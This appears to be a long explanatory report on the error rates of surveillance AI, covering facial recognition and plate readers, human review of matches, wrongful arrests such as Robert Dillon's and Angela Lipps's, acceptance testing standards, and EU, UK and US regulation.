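Some drivers hide, alter or copy number plates, which works on ordinary roads because it does not depend on a weakness in the software. Copied plates do the most harm to others, because the camera reads them correctly and the real owner is fined or stopped by the police. Comparing the car's make and colour with the registration record exposes many copies, but not those on identical cars.

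Evidence that patterned clothing can hide people from detectors comes mostly from laboratories. In *AdvSerial* (2026), printed patterns made detectors for cameras on street infrastructure less likely to find people in benchmark tests, especially in poor visibility. Those tests used short distances and a fixed camera tilt. On a street, people walk past at many distances, their clothes fold, and the camera may run a different detector from the one the pattern was designed for. Success in a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a pattern would hide anyone for a whole walk past a camera.

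## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Asked about errors, most operators say that a person checks the result before anyone acts on it. How much this protects people depends on what the reviewer has to compare. Police in Roseville could catch misread number plates because anyone can tell an 8 from a 9 in a clear picture. Face searches rely on a reviewer to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger, which is much harder.

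### Comparing two strangers

Psychologists measure how well people match faces by showing them pairs of photographs. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes the short form of a standard test from Glasgow, in which people judge whether each of 40 pairs shows one person or two. Half the pairs show the same person, photographed minutes apart with different cameras. The test is easier than comparing a blurred security picture with a custody photograph from years earlier.

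People still do badly at matching faces. In a 2026 article republished by the University of Reading, psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray give error rates of up to 32.5% on one standard test and 34% on another. *Individual differences in the detection, matching and memory of faces* reports average accuracy of 66–68% across three experiments. Guessing gives 50% when half the pairs match, so a score of 67% is about what someone would get by knowing the answer a third of the time and guessing the rest.

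A police face search is harder still, because the software returns a list of lookalikes and the right person may not be on it. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* simulated this task with commercial software and real passport photographs. Untrained people made errors on more than half of the lists. Passport officers, who check about 60 such lists a day, did no better than students.

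Specialists do better. In the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and others, suing on behalf of a wrongly arrested man, put the average error rate of professional facial examiners at about 30% on simulated searches. Some police forces also select "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports that they still had an advantage when compared with facial examiners on difficult tests. A force that wants good reviewers should test them, because years in the job are a poor guide to ability.

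Ritchie and Gray use the human error rates to defend the software, which makes far fewer mistakes on comparable tasks. Their argument is sound, but it also weakens the case for human review. About one in 170 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2026 was false, or about 10 in every 1,700. A reviewer who looked only at the two pictures and erred a third of the time would reject about seven of those 10, along with 563 correct alerts. Officers in the street can also ask for a name or an identity document, which makes their check worth having.

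### When the machine answers first

Reviewers usually see the software's suggested answer before they make their own judgment. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with a label such as "same person" or "different people". Most labels were right, some were wrong and some marked the pair as unresolved. In all three experiments, people judged the pairs less accurately when the label was wrong.

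In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were. Some first saw a decision that supposedly came from a computer or another person, and others saw none. Seeing a decision shifted the ratings, and it made no difference whether the volunteers thought a computer or a person had made it. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved a match may therefore be biased too.

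*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that when faces were masked, reviewers were less accurate and relied more on the algorithm, but were just as confident. Blurred or shadowed images also hide much of the face, so the same probably happens with security footage.

Reviewers who follow a label that is usually right may make fewer errors overall, but the operator employs them to catch the labels that are wrong, and following those does harm. The volunteers in these experiments knew that nobody would go to jail because of their answers. Police officers may take more care, but the passport officers' results give little reason to expect them to be more accurate.

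A displayed score can mislead in the same way. A "93% match" measures how alike two templates are on the maker's own scale, not the chance that the pictures show the same person. Florida's shared police database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If the software wrongly matched, for example, one picture in a million (an invented rate), a search would return about 38 wrong pictures, all with high scores, even if the culprit had never been photographed.

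### Seconds per alert

The time available for each decision is easy to calculate:

seconds per alert = reviewers × working seconds per shift / alerts per shift

A reviewer who handles 1,000 alerts in a seven-hour shift has 25 seconds for each, including the time to open the picture and record a decision. The single officer on duty in Cannes had about 30 seconds. Lists of candidates from face searches take longer to review. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, officers had six seconds for each pair on the Glasgow test. At that pace, a list of 20 candidates takes two minutes, so one person could check at most 210 lists in a shift without a break.

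More time alone does not solve the problem. A passport officer who reviewed sixty lists a day and did nothing else would have seven minutes for each, yet officers with that workload did no better than students. Reviewers get no new information by looking longer at the same two pictures. They can get it by checking where a suspect was on the day, but that takes much more than 25 seconds.

### Cases that never reach the reviewer

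A reviewer who sees only what the software has flagged cannot find what it missed. If the software has a recall of R and the reviewer accepts a share a of the real cases it reports, then

recall after review = R × a

Human review can't raise recall, because a reviewer can at most accept all of the machine's correct matches. If the machine's recall is 89%, as in the National Physical Laboratory's test of Apollo 4, and the reviewer accepts two-thirds of the correct matches, the combined recall is 59%. Review can, however, remove false alarms.

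In a face search of stored images, the software may rank the right person low on the list, and an analyst may pass only one name to the detective. The detective then can't see how many other people scored almost as high.

### From a search result to a cell

By July 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States in which police had relied on an incorrect face match. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs.

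The case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, shows how this happens, though the account comes from his lawsuit and no court has ruled on it yet. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer photographed a screen playing the security video, and the county sheriff's office apparently ran the photos through a face search. A sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features" with Dillon.

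The investigating officer phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to the town and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Police then showed six photographs to the restaurant manager. She chose Dillon's and said she was completely sure, although she had been too busy that night to see everything. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the culprit, while police normally choose the other faces in a line-up because they resemble the suspect. The manager was therefore likely to find Dillon the closest match, guilty or not.

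Several facts suggested that Dillon was not the culprit. The manager had called the culprit a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county during the three days around the crime. The officer left all this out of his warrant request and, according to the lawsuit, never asked the restaurant for its payment or online ordering records. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and his arrest record has been wiped, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

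The detectives who investigated Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, did not know who had run the face search that identified her. Yu and Wessler, in *more than a dozen wrongful arrests*, describe how a bank investigator sent a picture of a woman who had defrauded banks in Maryland to an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that software had identified her, but told two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. The same search result supported charges in all three counties.

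Detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams had ever been to Maryland, which she had not, or follow up a name on a fraudulent cheque. She spent six months in jail in 2021 before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

A woman used a fake identity card at banks in Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in a neighbouring town ran a face search on the card, and the software suggested a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, from Tennessee. A fake card may carry somebody else's picture, so even a correct match to the card would not have shown who was using it. Lipps differed from the woman on the security video in build, features and tattoos, but a Fargo detective obtained a warrant. Lipps lost her home and car while she was in custody, according to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank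 theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

Police arrested her in July 2025. She spent months in a Tennessee jail, partly because of alleged probation violations in an unrelated case, and then went to North Dakota. Prosecutors dropped the charges and she was freed on Christmas Eve, after bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. In September 2026 she sued for $10 million.

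The true number of such arrests is certainly higher than 15. The ACLU's list doesn't include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. New York's Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Only one New York case is on the ACLU's list, so these sources together point to about 22. Others may never come to light, because a defendant who doesn't know about the search can't challenge it. The total number of searches is unknown but very large (New York's police alone ran about 26,000 in 2025), so the count cannot give an error rate.

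### What makes a review work

Police in Jacksonville Beach and Florence already had policies that treated a face match only as a lead. The Jacksonville Beach policy did not specify what other evidence an officer needed, so an officer could count a line-up built around the match as that evidence. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled in Osorio's case that police may not arrest someone on an AI match alone (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The ruling lets his lawsuit against the detective continue.

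Evidence is independent of a face match only if it does not rest on the suspect's resemblance to the culprit. Payment records, phone locations and height meet this test, but a second look at the same photographs does not. Detroit's police may no longer request a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up, and Indiana has a similar law. The ACLU lists wrongful arrests in Detroit from 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since the city accepted this rule in 2024. That is weak evidence that the rule works, because at the earlier rate there would be about a 30% chance of two years without a case. There may also be recent cases that are not yet known, since the arrest of Kimberlee Williams took almost five years to become public.

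Looking for independent evidence would take few staff. If each of New York's 26,000 searches produced a suspect and an officer spent half an hour checking each suspect's whereabouts, the work would occupy seven or eight people full-time.

In a blind review, the reviewer judges the pictures without seeing the software's answer, its score or a colleague's decision. The experiments with labels support hiding all three. Victoria's phone-camera contractor has two people judge each image independently, though nobody has published how many errors this catches. If two reviewers each err on a third of pairs, independently of each other, and a match needs both votes, they accept only 11% of the wrong matches but also only 44% of the right ones. A majority of three is wrong 26% of the time, hardly better than one person, so better reviewers help more than additional ones.

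Operators can measure a reviewer's errors by mixing test cases with known answers into the queue. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Without such tests, a good record may not show that a reviewer catches mistakes, since someone who approved every Metropolitan Police alert would be right 169 times out of 170. If a reviewer misses a third of wrong matches, about 85 planted wrong matches are enough to measure that rate to within ten percentage points.

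Reviewers also need the power to reject a match, and someone has to make sure the review takes place. New York police policy requires a colleague to look at each match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it. The department's Intelligence Division skipped the supervisor's review in about 8,700 searches, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a vendor's account of a report by the city's investigators. The evidence that reviewers need the power to reject matches comes from cases rather than experiments. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, for an offence committed by a man who was 5 feet 6. His lawyer says that prosecutors continued the case after the defence told them of evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. A rejection must therefore be able to stop a case after an arrest as well as before it.

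## What tests and rules must a system pass?

A human reviewer can reject a wrong match but cannot find a missed one, so an operator has to test the system to learn how often it fails. The most developed rules for these tests come from biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or other features. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795, *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), distinguishes three methods. In a technology evaluation, testers run the software on stored recordings. In a scenario evaluation, recruited people use the whole system in a simulated application. In an operational evaluation, testers measure the system's performance in its actual setting, on the public it serves.

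### Replay, staged trial and live use

Figures for Essex Police's facial recognition system are available from all three settings at the same threshold of 55, though the software version may differ between them.

| Method | What happened | Listed people recognised (TPIR) | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran video from 2022 through the software | 89% | 1 in 5,700 passages, with 18,000 faces listed |
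| Staged trial | Cambridge researchers sent recruited people past the force's cameras | 50.7% | Extremely rare |
| Live use | The force scanned the public after resuming in April 2026 | Unknown | None in 353,000 faces |

The live figures come from a company announcement, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. With no false alerts in 353,000 faces, the true rate could be as high as about one in 118,000, which is still very low.

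Replaying a recording lets testers compare two products on exactly the same walks, but only with the cameras and streets in that recording. A staged trial uses the force's own equipment and site. Live use includes the real public, but nobody knows which wanted people walked past without an alert. According to slides in NIST's *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting*, operators can count alerts from their records but need extra observation to turn those counts into error rates.

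Testing facial recognition only on real suspects exposes the public to the errors the test is supposed to measure. Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police held ten "operational" trials that targeted wanted people, and researchers cited in the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* questioned whether these were mere trials.

The standard explains how to measure performance but sets no pass mark. It doesn't cover human factors or people who try to fool the system, so a test can conform to it without including the officer who judges the alert, as NPL's did. Until a correction in September 2024, the standard gave the formula TPIR = 1 − FPIR, under which a system that never raised an alert would get a perfect score. The correct formula is TPIR = 1 − FNIR, where FNIR is the false negative identification rate, the share of passages by listed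 people in which the system fails to name them.

### Pass marks for detectors, cameras and robots

Traffic engineers have standards for specifying monitoring devices and deciding whether to accept them. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Highway Traffic Monitoring Devices* recommends that a purchase order state the device's function, the data it must supply, the accuracy required and the conditions in which it has to work. The companion *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating Performance of Highway Traffic Monitoring Devices* describes two field tests, one to approve a new type of device and one to verify it on site, after which the buyer accepts or rejects the device. Both documents date from 2009, and ASTM reapproved them in 2024.

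The buyer still has to choose the right accuracy figure. In Split, DataFromSky would have met a requirement of 95% accuracy across all vehicles while missing a third of the motorcycles at the stop lines. This failure would have been clear under a contract that set a requirement for each class of vehicle and compared vehicles one by one rather than in total.

British enforcement cameras face stricter rules. The Home Office's *Speedmeter, Traffic Light and Prohibited Lane Enforcement Camera Handbook* sets performance tests for speed meters and for cameras that enforce traffic lights and prohibited lanes. Courts accept evidence from a device only if the minister has approved its type. Suppliers commission the tests themselves but must provide impartial evidence, according to the Home Office's *Submission process guidance*.

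The speed test shows what a concrete acceptance test looks like. Home Office's *Frequently asked questions* cites the international rule: out of 500 measurements, none may overstate the speed by more than 3 km/h, or by more than 3% above 100 km/h. If a device overstated by more than that once in 100 readings, its chance of passing would be

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

A device that made a serious error once in 1,000 readings would pass the test about 61% of the time. The test therefore screens out bad designs but cannot show that serious errors happen less than once in a few hundred readings. In Switzerland, the metrology institute METAS approves the type and then also verifies that each individual device complies, according to its *Red light and speed measuring instruments*.

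The British handbook does not cover phone and seat belt detectors, and a test of 500 pictures would be far too small for them. A detector that wrongly flagged one driver in 1,000 would pass such a test six times in ten, yet at Queensland's 208 million checks a year it would produce about 208,000 false flags.

Warehouse machinery has detailed safety standards, but they mostly concern sensors that do not need to recognise what they detect. Under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, testers place two cylinders in the truck's path: one 200 millimetres thick and 600 long, lying on the floor like a body, and one 70 millimetres thick and 400 tall, standing upright like a leg. The truck's safety functions must also have less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. That limit covers faults such as a broken circuit, but not a working camera whose software fails to recognise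 a crouching person. This is one reason such trucks commonly rely on laser scanners, which react to any object, to stop for people.

### What to put in a contract

Essex Police bought its system partly because of results the supplier provided from two US government tests in 2022. The force started regular deployments in August 2024, but the Cambridge research did not begin until January 2025, and NPL's report appeared in March 2026. If a buyer makes payment depend on such tests, it gets the results while it can still refuse the product.

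Error rates have to be for the threshold and site that the buyer will use. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the force chose its threshold with advice from Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser. He advised against going above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, and thought that a drop to 51 was not necessarily worthwhile. It would raise the share of listed people recognised by 1.7 percentage points and the share of false alarms by 0.23 points. The second figure appears to refer to NPL's list of 180,000 faces, so with 18,000 it would be about 0.023 points. If 100,000 people pass, 20 of them on the list, then

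extra people found = 20 × 0.017 ≈ 0.3

extra false alerts = 100,000 × 0.00023 ≈ 23

The force would stop or check about 70 more innocent people for each additional wanted person it found. These numbers support Taylor's advice, and any buyer can do the same calculation before choosing a setting.

Missed events need a separate pass mark. Suppose a contract allows an intruder alarm to miss at most 10% of intrusions. Staff enter the forbidden zone 100 times, at different hours and in different weather, and reject the system if it misses more than five entries. A system with a true miss rate of 10% would pass about 6% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would pass about 92% of the time. The buyer and supplier can agree in advance on these risks of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one.

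Comparing recognition rates between groups of people takes larger tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 90% and 80%, a buyer needs about 200 people in each group. NPL's test had 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white volunteers. Each volunteer walked past repeatedly, which helps, but ten walks by one person are less informative than one walk by each of ten people.

A system needs a new test after each update. After the Cambridge study, Corsight told Essex Police that it had reduced the disparity between groups. When the force explained its decision to return to a threshold of 55, it did not mention repeating the Cambridge walk with the new version. It relied partly on records of past alerts and arrests, which showed no disparity but do not include the people the system missed. It also said that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications, although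 NPL had found significant differences at threshold 50. Essex Police does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so it would struggle to tell whether an imbalance came from the list or the software.

A contract can also require a log of software versions. With such a log, Victoria would have known what software its phone-detection cameras were running. The contract can give the buyer the right to publish test results, so that commercial secrecy is no longer a reason to withhold them, as Queensland's transport department claimed it was.

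### The European Union

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. For these exceptions to apply, the member state must have passed a law allowing them, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted people, so a London-style deployment with a watchlist of 15,000 or more names would probably be illegal. The ban does not cover software that doesn't identify people, such as the event detectors that France's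 RIPOST law permits until 2030.

The Act classes other uses as high-risk, including facial recognition on recorded footage, safety components in the management of road traffic, and systems that monitor workers' behaviour. A tunnel alarm for stopped cars is probably a safety component, but a program that counts vehicles for planners is not. Cameras that score van drivers probably fall under worker monitoring. The list does not name plate readers or cameras that issue traffic fines.

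Makers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, build in event logs and state the system's tested accuracy in its instructions, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate. They must also collect data on how it performs after sale. Operators must assign competent people to oversee it. For facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police.

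The Act requires accuracy to be measured, but it sets no minimum score and does not oblige each operator to count misses at its own site. A public register will list most high-risk systems, but police entries go into a closed section. The yearly reports on real-time facial recognition cover how often authorities approved its use, but not how often the system was wrong.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, according to the National Law Review (July 2026). The ban on real-time use still applies.

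Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advises Britain not to copy the Act, whose safeguards it calls "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The criticism has some merit, because police who are not allowed to scan a crowd in real time can search the recording afterwards under looser conditions, and the effect on the people filmed may be much the same.

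In one of Europe's clearest enforcement cases, Spain's regulator used older data protection law to fine the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021. Mercadona had scanned the faces of everyone who entered some of its shops to find people whom courts had barred. It had no legal basis for scanning all its customers, however accurate the software was.

### The United Kingdom

No British statute sets an accuracy level for facial recognition or requires police to publish error rates. The limit of one false alert per 1,000 people comes from police guidance. Public bodies do have a general duty to consider equality, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal applied it to facial recognition in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. The court ruled that South Wales Police had broken the law by never taking reasonable steps to check whether its software was biased by race or sex. The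 judges did not accept the maker's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. The ruling requires forces to look for bias but does not specify how, and it helps explain why Essex Police commissioned two studies.

The government's November 2026 plans go further. The Home Office promises that all such technologies must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. A statutory code would set standards for police, and shops and other businesses would get a separate code. The framework would apply in England and Wales, and systems would need continuing review, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

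The announcement does not require a test with each force's own cameras or publication of the results. A replay like NPL's could therefore meet its requirements, even if a staged trial at the site found only half of the wanted people. Publication would matter because police chiefs learned of the bias in the Police National Database's software more than a year before the data protection regulator did.

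William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but asked who would judge whether a given technology works, how national standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough money. According to the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he has also seen police forces operate live facial recognition differently. In mid-November he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. On 25 November Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies deliver the promised benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

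### The United States

American rules come mostly from states and cities, and they vary in what they ask an agency to measure.

| Law | Use | Measured accuracy | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State, 2020 | Facial recognition by government agencies | Test in operational conditions before use in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Report that includes the rate of false matches |
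| Virginia, 2022 | Facial recognition by local police | At least 98% true positives in a test by the standards institute NIST, and little variation between groups | Yearly figures on searches and leads |
| California, 2015 | Licence plate readers | None | Policy that describes steps to keep the data accurate |
| California, 2023 | Speed cameras in six pilot cities | Yearly calibration by an independent laboratory | Impact report before the cameras start |

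Washington's law comes closest to requiring accuracy in use, though an agency can satisfy it with a single test before launch. A system can meet Virginia's requirement of 98% true positives and still often return wrong faces. At the lowest threshold NPL tested, the old program behind Britain's Police National Database would have met it despite returning a wrong face in a third of the searches for people not in the database. The program would have failed only the requirement on variation between groups.

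Some cities avoid the measurement problem by restricting the technology, as Detroit does with its rule on warrants. San Francisco went further in 2019 and banned city agencies from using facial recognition.

Other plate reader laws regulate how police handle the data or what they must do before a stop. New Hampshire requires police to delete a reading within three minutes if it matches nothing of interest. A 2025 Virginia law makes Roseville's main safeguard compulsory by requiring officers to confirm an alert, or find independent grounds for suspicion, before they stop a car.

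In October 2025 California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon under the state's plate reader law for sharing plate data with police in other states. The case concerns who may see the readings, not whether they are accurate. The law did not require Roseville to check its alerts, and a city that never counted its misreadings could still comply by publishing a policy that described how it planned to correct them.
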